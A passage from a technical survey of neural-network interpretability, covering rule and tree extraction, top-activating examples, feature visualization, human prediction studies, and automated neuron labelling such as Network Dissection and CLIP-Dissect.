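In network A, $h_1$ responds to "$x_1$ without $x_2$". In network B, it responds to "at least one of $x_1$ and $x_2$". A tree that tests $x_1$ and then $x_2$ has 100% fidelity to both networks, and a program given only inputs and outputs cannot distinguish the networks. One of the tree's two lower tests applies when $x_1 = 0$ and the other when $x_1 = 1$, but none of the four hidden units responds to exactly the inputs that reach either test.

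A rule for each unit does better, but it can still leave out information the network uses. The rule "at least one of them" correctly states when $h_1$ is on in network B, but the output also depends on whether $h_1$ is 1 or 2. When both inputs are 1, the second unit's contribution has to cancel that of $h_1$ exactly.

### Turning a network into an exact tree

The conversion by Nguyen and colleagues keeps both the hidden units and their exact values. It works because a ReLU that is on passes its weighted sum along unchanged, and one that is off passes on 0. Once we know which units are on, the rest of the calculation is linear. For the second hidden layer, the sums before the ReLU are

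$$z^{(2)} = W_2 D_1 (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ hold the weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ hold the biases, and $D_1$ keeps the first-layer units that are on and sets the others to 0. Every test of whether a second-layer unit is on therefore becomes a test of a weighted sum of the original inputs.

Each level of the tree checks one hidden unit, with one branch for on and one for off. A complete path fixes the on/off pattern and ends in a linear formula for the output. With $n$ hidden units there are up to $2^n$ patterns. Network A has two units, so its full tree has four paths, but both units can't be on at once because $x_1$ would have to be both larger and smaller than $x_2$. The conversion deletes contradictory paths like this one. The other three paths end in $x_1 - x_2$, $x_2 - x_1$ and 0.

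Nguyen and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of five units, which allow up to 1,024 on/off patterns. The exact trees had far fewer rules, from an average of 9.5 on a thyroid dataset to 282 for a network that steers a simulated sheepdog. This is partly because some patterns are geometrically impossible. With two inputs, for example, each first-layer unit divides the plane along a line, and five lines create at most 16 regions, so at least half of that layer's 32 patterns cannot occur.

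They compared the exact trees with two alternatives. One is a C5.0 tree that imitates the network's answers. The other, Extended C-Net, learns a C5.0 tree from the last hidden layer and uses the network's weights to translate its tests back to the inputs. These are averages over many networks:

| Dataset | Network accuracy | Fidelity: C5.0 | Fidelity: Extended C-Net | Fidelity: exact tree | Rules: C5.0 | Rules: Extended C-Net | Rules: exact tree |
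|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room occupancy | 98.9% | 99.95% | 99.96% | 100% | 2.5 | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Skin colour | 94.4% | 91.9% | 92.6% | 100% | 48.3 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Balance scale | 95.1% | 84.6% | 97.5% | 100% | 19.0 | 9.2 | 20.4 |
| HIGGS | 72.1% | 84.9% | 86.8% | 100% | 86.4 | 43.1 | 109.9 |

The exact tree gives the same output as the HIGGS network on every case, including the 28% that the network gets wrong. On room occupancy, two or three short rules almost perfectly reproduce the outputs of a network with ten hidden units. These rules are probably the best explanation for someone who only wants to predict the network's outputs, but they reveal very little about the ten units.

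The exact rules are hard to read because each one is a part of the network's arithmetic written out in full. In the skin-colour task, the network decides from the blue, green and red values of a colour whether it is human skin. One C5.0 rule classifies a colour as skin if blue is above 92, green is at most 157 and red is above 231. An exact rule for skin has eleven inequalities, one for each hidden unit and one for the output. The first is

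$$-0.47B + 1.51G + 0.04R > -5.23,$$

and the other ten are similar. Nguyen and colleagues made the rules easier to understand by fixing the red value and drawing the regions on a colour chart. This works well for three inputs, but a network with thirty inputs has no such chart. The number of branches can also become unmanageable, since thirty hidden units already allow more than a billion patterns.

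*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) argues that post hoc extraction leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap", and proposes networks that people can read directly as logical formulas. Exact conversion avoids this gap for ReLU networks, at least small ones, but the length of the resulting description remains a problem.

Seidel and Borghoff (2025), in *Deriving equivalent symbol-based decision models from feedforward neural networks*, also build trees from a network's internal activity. They trace an input's activations through the layers, turn them into a decision path, and combine the paths for different inputs into one tree. For deeper networks, they refine the path at each hidden layer. Their evidence is a set of worked examples and a software prototype, which show that the derivation is feasible but not that people find the trees easy to follow.

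### Rules from self-organising maps

A rule extracted from a self-organising map can give the range of values that defines a region, whereas LabelSOM only lists variable names. In *Data Mining using Rule Extraction from Kohonen Self-Organising Maps*, Malone, McGarry and colleagues obtain these ranges from the borders between regions. Their program uses the U-matrix to trace the borders where neighbouring prototypes differ most, then traces borders for each variable separately. If a variable's border lines up with the overall one, the program treats that variable as important and uses its average prototype value along the border as the threshold in a rule.

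For the iris data, this gave rules that a botanist could use directly. A flower is *setosa* if its petals are shorter than 2.8 cm and narrower than 0.75 cm, *versicolor* if they are between 2.8 and 5 cm long, and *virginica* if they are longer. The rules classified 95.3% of the flowers correctly. Accuracy was 71.9% on 32 lung-cancer cases with 56 variables, and 61.3% on a monk's problem, where the task is to identify which of 124 robots are "monks".

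Malone and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the fact that the rules can only reflect how well the map separates the classes. The monk's problem supports this. Its data set is the same size as the training set of the first monk's problem. Towell and Shavlik report that in that problem a robot is a monk if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. The extracted rules use head shape, the object the robot is holding, and whether it wears a tie, but not body shape or jacket colour. They may still describe the map's regions well, but the published percentages don't show whether they do, because they compare the rules with the true classes and not with the map.

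Other methods group the units first and then learn rules for the groups. *Interpretation of self-organizing maps with fuzzy rules* (2000) does this with fuzzy rules, in which a condition such as "the petals are short" can be partly true. The SIG* algorithm, which van Heerden reviews, produces rules that characterise each group and can add conditions that distinguish it from other groups. This addresses LabelSOM's problem with attributes that are shared but not distinctive. Van Heerden's HybridSOM can combine a map with any rule-extraction algorithm, so the readability of its rules depends on the algorithm chosen. Van Heerden tested HybridSOM against several existing rule extractors.

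### Matching activations to outside knowledge

A rule about hidden units becomes more useful if it comes with an equivalent rule in familiar terms. Mihelčić, Grubišić and Keber (2025), in *A redescription mining framework for post-hoc explaining and relating deep learning models*, search for such pairs, which they call redescriptions. One rule gives ranges of neuron activations, much like the bands in Dawson's value-unit networks. The other gives conditions on the data, and it can use variables that the network never received. The score for a pair is the Jaccard index,

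$$J = \frac{\text{cases that satisfy both rules}}{\text{cases that satisfy at least one}},$$

which is 1 if the two rules pick out exactly the same cases.

Mihelčić and colleagues give an example from a network that predicts levels of dementia. One rule requires three neurons in the penultimate layer to have activations within certain ranges, and the other sets ranges for five cognitive tests and biological indicators. Sixteen patients satisfied at least one rule and twelve satisfied both, so $J = 0.75$. Of the sixteen, eight had early cognitive impairment, seven had late impairment and one had Alzheimer's disease. They conclude that these neurons, at these activations, mainly help to detect early and late impairment.

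They also report a probability of less than one in a trillion that two unrelated rules of this size would overlap so much. This figure overstates the evidence because it applies only to two rules chosen in advance, whereas the program searches many candidates for pairs that overlap. Checking the pair on new patients would be a better test. Even a perfect match would support only an input-side label.

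Researchers have also extracted rules from language models. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) found that relatively simple rules approximate some features of attention layers reasonably well, while others are hard to capture in concise rules.

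## Labelling neurons in large networks by looking at what excites them

Odense and d'Avila Garcez rarely found a rule that was both short and accurate for a neuron deep inside a network. To label such neurons, researchers usually ignore the weights. They run many inputs through the model, pick out the ones that excite a neuron most, and look for something these inputs have in common.

### From a sorted list to a label

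The manual procedure has four steps:

1. Record the neuron's activation on every input in a probing dataset.
2. Sort the inputs by activation.
3. Look at the top-activating examples and guess a common theme.
4. Test the guess on inputs with weaker activations and on near misses, which seem to fit the theme but leave the neuron inactive.

For some language models, anyone can download the result of the first two steps. The table *pythia 12b neuron dataset examples* lists up to 64 short text snippets per neuron for Pythia-12B, an open model with 36 layers of about 20,500 neurons each. The top two snippets for the first neuron end in "Tri" and "the Arc de Tri", and both have an activation of 2.48. The obvious guess is that the neuron responds to the token "Tri". Since the activations are equal, the words before it probably make no difference.

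The fourth step takes the most work, and people often skip it. *Curve Detectors* carries it out for a single neuron in an image-recognition network, 3b:379, because some of the experiments took a lot of manual labour. It plots the neuron's weighted sum instead of its activation after the ReLU. Images with sums of −0.1 and −50 both produce an activation of 0, but only the image at −0.1 came close to exciting the neuron.

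### Inputs made to order

A program can also construct an input that excites the neuron. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, trace this idea to a 2009 paper by Dumitru Erhan, which looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x \rVert = \rho} a(x),$$

where $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation and $\rho$ fixes the overall size of the input. Without that limit, the program could often raise the activation just by making all the numbers larger.

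The search starts from random noise. The program calculates how the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, then changes all the pixels a little in the direction that helps:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}.$$

The program rescales the image to size $\rho$ and repeats. For a first-layer neuron with weights $w$, the best input is $x^* = \rho\, w / \lVert w \rVert$, a picture of the neuron's own weights. With two weights of 3 and 4 and $\rho = 1$, the best input is (0.6, 0.8), which gives a weighted sum of 5. There is no such formula for deeper neurons, so the program has to search. In a network trained on handwritten digits, Erhan's method produced lines and curves for neurons in early layers and entire digits for neurons in late layers.

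In larger networks, the plain search tends to produce noise that excites the neuron but means nothing to a person. Later versions therefore steer the search towards recognisable images, for example by shifting or rotating the image slightly between steps. The best-known version comes from *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. The resulting image depends on the steering as well as the neuron. The method also suits images better than text, because pixels, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts.

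Synthesised images should be better than photographs at separating features that usually occur together. Dogs' eyes, for example, nearly always appear on dogs' faces, so photographs may not reveal which of the two excites a neuron, whereas a synthesised image could contain only eyes. But the 2017 article subtitled *How neural networks build up their understanding of images* acknowledges that the search usually finds one extreme example, while a dataset contains examples at every level of activation.

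### One neuron, three themes

A theme in the top-activating examples may come from the dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied a language model that represents a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. They treated each number in the final layer's vector as a neuron and looked at the ten sentences that gave it the highest values.

In a collection of Quora questions, the sentences that most excited neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, it seemed to respond to historical events, or to sentences that begin with a date. In sentences from novels, the top examples described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone using only one of these datasets would have had a clear label and no reason to doubt it.

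To find out how common this was, two annotators examined each set of ten sentences without knowing whether its sentences were top-activating or random. Some sets came from random directions (arbitrary weighted mixtures of all 768 numbers).

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
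| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. A clear theme in the ten inputs that most excite a neuron is therefore poor evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit, at least in BERT. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the study's four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by the way BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest out in any direction are often neighbours and share a topic. The datasets occupy separate regions, so the furthest sentences in each have different topics. A few unusual sentences also reach the top ten for many neurons. Among the Quora questions, the most unusual 1% took 48% of the top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared for 56 neurons. However, the themes still differed between datasets after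 the researchers removed such outliers.

Some meanings did hold across datasets. The researchers divided the sentences into fifths by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, against 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four datasets, but chance would produce almost none.

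The choice of dataset is still under discussion. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (November 2026), testingthewaters asked which texts had been used to support new claims that neurons in language models are readable, and suggested testing labels on gibberish, malicious prompts, system prompts, and patterns the model must learn from the prompt.

### Below the top ten

Even with a good dataset, the ten inputs that activate a neuron most are a tiny sample. Ten of the 164,246 Quora questions are 0.006% of the total. A neuron might have activations of 8 to 10 on 200 legal texts, and of 4 to 7 on 3,000 lines of dialogue and 3,000 pieces of code. Its top ten inputs, and even its top 200, would all be legal texts, but the label "legal text" would cover only about 3% of the inputs that activate it.

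Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They warn that many such polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one looks only at the examples that activate them most. They therefore divide the range from zero to the maximum activation into eleven equal intervals and sample from each. Sampling active inputs at random would return mostly weak activations, because strong ones are rare.

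A neuron's weaker activations don't always reveal a separate meaning. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic. It also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines, which suggests a broader label rather than a second one. Some activations that seemed unrelated occurred where the next word was "boat". The labelling tool missed the connection because it only considered the preceding text.

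### Can people predict a neuron's response?

Someone who understands a neuron from examples should be able to predict its response to a new input. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. Its units are channels, each of which applies the same weights at every position in the image. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly excited a unit and nine that excited it very little. They then picked which of two new photographs they thought excited the unit more.

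The ten participants in the main experiment were right 92% of the time when the reference images were photographs and 82% when they were synthesised. Guessing would give 50%, and people who saw no reference images did little better. Correct answers were also 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts and lay people did not differ significantly. With just one strongly activating image as a reference, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and 65% for synthesised images.

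The task was as easy as possible, because one of the new photographs was among the most exciting in the dataset and the other among the least. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues set a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) to test whether synthesised images isolate the cause of a unit's response. They made two copies of a photograph, covered a different part of each with a square patch, and asked participants which copy excited the unit more. They recruited 323 people online and also took the test themselves.

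The online participants answered correctly about 67% of the time with synthesised images, and nearly as often with photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the most important part. They still scored 60% with no reference images, so the images added only about seven percentage points. The study did not find the supposed advantage of synthesised images.

By 2023 image models had grown much larger, and some researchers hoped their units would be easier to interpret, because with more units, each one would need to serve fewer functions. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine models. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. With photographs as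 references, people scored around 80% on all of them. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and some newer ones were slightly harder.

The same study made the task slightly harder for two of the models. Instead of the most exciting photograph, it used one at the 99th percentile, which still excites the unit more than 99% of the dataset does. Accuracy dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthesised. The participants had evidently learned to recognise little beyond the extreme cases.

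Even the high scores on the easy task overstate what people understood. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task for two of the nine models, but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the unit. People were still right 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for the other, because they could rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating references. Measured against these baselines, the model with the lower original score (80% rather than 83%) is the more readable one.

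Colin and colleagues therefore designed tests that people could not answer by ruling out a second image. People either clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the unit to respond, or described the unit in their own words. The units were features from a sparse autoencoder rather than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of them active at once. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, people's clicks scored 86 for a model trained on labelled photographs and between 71 and 80 for four general-purpose models of similar size.

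People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, one of those four models, even though it had the lowest score for clicks and people's descriptions of its features agreed the least. People's confidence that they understand a unit is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they do.

Features that respond to a small part of the image were easier to read. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) likewise warns that top-activating images may fail to explain features that are spread across the image. Across the six models in Colin and colleagues' study, the correlation between how concentrated the responses were and the click score was 0.91. But six models is a small sample, and the 2023 study found no reliable relationship of this kind across individual units.

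### Pictures unrelated to the unit's job

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a synthesised image can have nothing to do with how a unit responds to photographs. They took a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to donuts. They also trained a detector $E$ that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from the synthesis process. With a large constant $k$, they could then build a new unit:

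$$A = \text{ReLU}\big(F - k(1 - E)\big) + \text{ReLU}\big(D - kE\big).$$

On a photograph, $E = 1$, so the donut term disappears and $A$ responds to feathers. During synthesis, $E = 0$, so the feather term disappears and the program draws a donut. Geirhos and colleagues replaced every unit in the last layer of a classifier in this way, and its accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. This result matters to an outside auditor inspecting a model that someone else may have altered, but it doesn't show that ordinary networks contain such circuits.

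For ordinary networks, Geirhos and colleagues used last-layer units, whose correct labels are known because each unit stands for a class such as "cat". They compared the activity that a synthesised cat image and real cat images produce in the layers below. Through the first two thirds of the network, the synthesised image was no more similar to real images of its class than images of other classes were. They conclude that synthesised images don't explain how the network processes photographs. The label "cat" would still be right, so the finding weakens claims about how a unit works more than claims about what excites it.

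Geirhos and colleagues also prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing a unit's least and most exciting inputs can't guarantee a better prediction of its activation than guessing the midpoint. For example, suppose a unit has a single input $x$ between 0 and 1, and its activation is either $x^{10}$ or $1 - (1-x)^{10}$. Both functions rise steadily from 0 to 1, so they have the same least and most exciting inputs. At $x = 0.5$, however, the first is about 0.001 and the second is about 0.999.

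This is a worst-case result, and people in Borowski's experiment predicted responses from synthesised images fairly well. The argument also applies to top-activating photographs if nobody looks at the rest of the unit's activation range. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised images to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them.

### Time, coverage and agreement

Colin and colleagues analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people, who were each paid $2.95 for a session of 10 to 13 minutes. That averages roughly 20 seconds per response, including time spent on the instructions. Testing a label takes many responses. In the 2023 study, 30 people judged each unit, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that covering all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

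Language models are far larger. One person spending a minute on each neuron in Pythia-12B would need more than 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. Manual projects therefore cover small samples, while language models can now write labels for a few cents per neuron. Programs can also help choose which units a person should examine. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes automatic measures of how clearly a unit's examples share a theme, and checks them against people's judgements.

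Agreement between labellers is harder to interpret than the percentages suggest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, recommends Cohen's kappa or a similar measure, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each person answered at random but said "yes" as often as before. For random directions in BERT, the annotators agreed on 82% of the sets. But they saw a pattern about 91% of the time, so chance alone would give 83%, and $\kappa$ is about −0.1. For neurons, $p_o$ is 92% and $p_e$ is 73%, which gives a respectable 0.7. These values assume that the two annotators were equally ready to see patterns.

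Annotators differed a great deal in how many patterns they found. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets. Two people who agree that a pattern exists may also give it different names.

### A median score of zero

Bricken and colleagues had one person rate 162 neurons and sparse-autoencoder features from a language model with a single layer and 512 neurons. The rater, Adam Jermyn, was one of the researchers but didn't know which items were neurons. He first formed an interpretation from examples across the whole range of activations and from the tokens that the unit promotes. He then gave points for:

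- confidence in the interpretation (0 to 3)
- how well the strongly activating tokens fit it (0 to 5)
- how well the promoted tokens fit it (0 to 3)
- a clear gap in strength between promoted tokens that fit and those that don't, if some don't (0 or 1)
- how specific the interpretation is (0 to 3)

The maximum score is 14 rather than 15, because the point for a gap is only available when some promoted tokens don't fit. Jermyn scored each of 412 activation intervals separately. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

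The rubric is stricter than a search for a theme in the top ten examples, because it covers weaker activations and combines input-side with output-side evidence. Someone could have given many of the same neurons a plausible label from their strongest examples alone. The blinding makes it unlikely that a preference for features produced the gap, though a rater who had spent months with features might still recognise them. There was no second rater, so we can't tell how much the scores depended on Jermyn's judgement.

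A median of 0 for neurons in one tiny model is also weak evidence about large models. In a preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, a much larger language model, Cammarata found that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. The figure depends on how many weak activations are included.

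## Automated labelling by matching units to a list of known concepts

A program can label thousands of units without anyone looking at them, provided that it knows which concepts each input contains. It compares a unit's activity with the marks for every concept on a list, and the best match becomes the label. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, write this as

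$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in C}\ \text{sim}(f, c; D),$$

where $f$ is the unit's activation, $C$ is the list of concepts and $D$ is the probing dataset. Each concept is also a function, $c(x)$, which is 1 if input $x$ contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't, or a probability in between. Methods differ in where these marks come from, when a unit counts as active, and how they score the match. All of them produce input-side labels.

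### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, applied this scheme to image networks. They merged several image collections into one, called Broden, with marks for 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the marks apply to single pixels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The method labels a unit in four steps:

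1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the marked image and keep the pixels above the threshold. These pixels are the unit's mask, $M(x)$.
4. Compare the mask with the area $L_c(x)$ marked for each concept $c$.

The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

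$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the Jaccard index applied to pixels. Mihelčić and colleagues used the same index for pairs of rules. A unit's label is the concept with the highest IoU, and the unit counts as a detector for that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

That cut-off is lenient. If the mask and the marked area cover 100 pixels each and share only 8, the IoU is 8/192, or about 0.042, which passes. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors counted in a network but not how networks rank.

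The activation threshold also limits which labels are possible. The mask covers 0.5% of all positions by construction, and the IoU of two areas can't exceed the smaller divided by the larger. A concept that covers more than about 12.5% of the pixels, or less than about 0.02%, therefore can't reach 0.04, however well the unit tracks it. With a threshold at the top 1%, the range would be 0.04% to 25%. (These limits are approximate, because the calculation leaves out images with no marks of the concept's type.)

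To check the labels, raters looked at the 15 images that most strongly activated each unit, with the active regions highlighted, and said whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, respectively. These figures cover only units that people had already found interpretable, 194 of the 256 in the last convolutional layer. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, also report that acceptance depended on the type of concept, with raters accepting 75% of the object labels but only 39% of the texture labels in the last convolutional layer.

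Network Dissection also gives some support to labelling single units rather than arbitrary directions. When Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units with 256 random mixtures that preserved all the information, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. In BERT, by contrast, annotators saw patterns in random directions as often as in neurons. The two studies used very different networks and very different tests. Zhou and colleagues note that the images that most strongly activated some mixtures, such as one for heads, looked highly consistent even though the IoU over the whole dataset was lower than for a single unit.

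A later version replaced the hand-made marks with the output of a segmentation model, which predicts what each pixel shows. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) applied this version to VGG-16, a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, using 1,825 concepts and a 1% threshold. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Some concepts, such as "airplane", matched several units.

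One unit labelled "airplane" had an IoU of only 9%, yet a threshold on its activation separated airplanes from other objects in a different dataset with 85.6% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. A label can therefore be useful even when its IoU is low. Low scores are partly due to errors in the segmentation model, whose own average IoU on objects was 23.4%.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) argues that a unit's overlap with a concept doesn't show that the unit plays that concept's role in the network. The 2020 study tested this by ablation. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree. When all four were removed, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where chance is 50%. According to Feucht and Bau, removing the snow unit alone reduced accuracy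 by 9–10%. These units therefore affect the network's answer in a way that fits their labels.

### Combining concepts with "and", "or" and "not"

Network Dissection labels one unit in a scene classifier "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, found that the label "bullring or pitch or volleyball court" raises the IoU to 0.12. A ten-concept formula that adds other sports grounds and excludes football fields and railings reaches 0.17. The unit seems to respond to sports grounds in general.

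Their program uses a beam search to build such formulas one concept at a time. It keeps the ten best formulas so far, extends each with every concept on the list in turn, scores the results and again keeps the best ten. This search can miss the best formula if an early part of that formula scores badly. Trying every formula is infeasible, because ten concepts from their list of 1,105, joined by "and", "or" or "and not", allow about $5 \times 10^{34}$ formulas. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) includes a faster beam search that estimates each formula's IoU first and stops when the remaining candidates can't enter the top group.

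Across the 512 units of the last convolutional layer, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination and that the other 31% were polysemantic. Of the 88 meaningful units, 10 responded to a narrower version of a listed concept, such as "water or river, but not blue".

Some of the gain from longer formulas could be chance. Suppose a formula has intersection $I$ and union $U$ with the unit's mask. We add "or $c$", where $c$ covers $s$ new pixels, of which $o$ lie inside the mask. The score improves whenever

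$$\frac{I + o}{U + s - o} > \frac{I}{U}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \frac{o}{s - o} > \frac{I}{U}.$$

At an IoU of 0.059, adding a concept raises the IoU if 5.6% of the new concept's pixels fall inside the unit's mask. Some concepts in Broden have as few as ten images, so a response to one of them may be enough. The search tries over a thousand concepts at every step and keeps the one that fits best. A higher IoU on the same images is therefore weak evidence that the added terms are meaningful.

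Even an accurate formula can be hard to interpret. One unit's best short formula was "cradle or autobus or fire escape". Mu and Andreas concluded from the images that the unit detects vertical rails, a concept that Broden doesn't contain.

### Marks from an image-text model

CLIP is a model that converts images and texts into vectors, so that an image and a text that describes it get similar ones. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, use it in place of hand-made marks. For image $x_i$ and concept $t_j$, CLIP supplies vectors $I_i$ and $T_j$, and their inner product,

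$$P_{ij} = I_i \cdot T_j,$$

measures how well the concept fits the image. The program averages the unit's activation over each image, then looks for the concept whose column of $P$ best matches these averages.

The labels depend heavily on how the match between a unit and a concept is scored. SoftWPMI, the best score in CLIP-Dissect's tests, uses only the 100 images that activate the unit most. A concept scores higher the better it fits these images, with slightly more weight on the strongest, and loses points if it also fits the top images of other units. This penalty lowers the score of a word such as "photo", which might fit every image but wouldn't distinguish this unit.

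Oikarinen and Weng tested the method against known answers by labelling the 1,000 class units in the final layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier. The concept list was the class names, and the images were like those used in training. The method gave 95% of the units exactly the right name, compared with 15.9% for plain cosine similarity, a simpler score. People also judged the descriptions of 500 randomly chosen hidden and output units, and on average 65.5% were a good match.

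The method is also fast. It labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took over four hours and compositional explanations took over fourteen. But it doesn't use information about where in the image a unit responds, which makes small patterns harder to identify. Oikarinen and Weng also expect it to work poorly on specialised images that CLIP handles badly, such as astronomical ones.

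### Weighted sums of concepts

The methods so far describe a unit's strongest responses. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect those responses account for. They ablated the units of ResNet-50 one at a time and recorded how the network's accuracy and error changed on each image. The 0.2% of images that activated a unit most strongly, which are all that CLIP-Dissect uses, accounted for 1.5% of the unit's total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%.

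Their alternative predicts the activation itself with a weighted sum of up to ten concepts:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x).$$

The probabilities come from existing labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. Suppose a unit has a weight of 3 for snow and 1 for dogs. The prediction is 3 for a ski slope, 1 for a dog on a lawn and 4 for a dog in the snow. The formula "snow or dog" is true of all three pictures, so it can't distinguish them. A similar real unit, neuron 136 in ResNet-50, responds strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dogs, but earlier methods found only the snow.

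*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) handles weaker activations by finding a separate formula for each activation range. Oikarinen and Weng object that this leaves a reader with 15 interacting concepts per unit. A weighted sum of concepts is shorter, but it cannot fully describe a unit that responds to dogs only when there is snow.

The weighted sums were fitted on 70% of the images and tested on another 20%, which guards against chance fits. For ResNet-50, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.38, against 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.12 for Network Dissection. This comparison favours the weighted sums, because they were fitted to predict the full range of activations and the other methods weren't designed to. A harder test replaced the unit's activation with the prediction and measured how much of the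 network's performance remained. On a scale where the unit's average activation scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1, the weighted sums scored 0.073 and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.022, so even the weighted sums left out most of what the units did for the network.

### Concept induction, with a test on new images

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, take their concepts from an ontology of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia's categories. They apply the method to a layer of 64 units in a network that recognises ten kinds of scene. For each unit, images that produce at least 80% of its maximum activation are positive examples, and those that produce at most 20% are negative examples. A logic program then searches for a class, or a combination of classes, that covers the positive examples and excludes the negative ones. It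 ranks candidates by the share of all examples they classify correctly.

An image is linked to the ontology only through objects that people have marked in it and whose names exactly match the name of a class. The program can therefore choose only from these matching classes and the broader classes above them, which number far fewer than two million.

To test the proposed label "crosswalk" for unit 1, Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for crosswalks and ran 186 of the results through the network. They count a label as confirmed if its unit is active on at least 80% of such images, and this unit was active on 88.7%. It was active on only 28.9% of the images found with the other units' labels. They then used another 47 crosswalk images for a Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the activations in two groups. The average activation was 4.17 for crosswalks and 0.67 for the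 other images, a difference extremely unlikely to arise by chance.

The second test is necessary because the 80% rule ignores the other images, so a unit that responds to almost everything could satisfy the rule. Of the 20 units with confirmed labels, 19 passed the second test and unit 0, labelled "building", failed. Passing shows only that the unit responds more strongly to what the label describes than to other images. The label "crosswalk" for unit 1 may be too narrow, because other pictures of roads also activated that unit.

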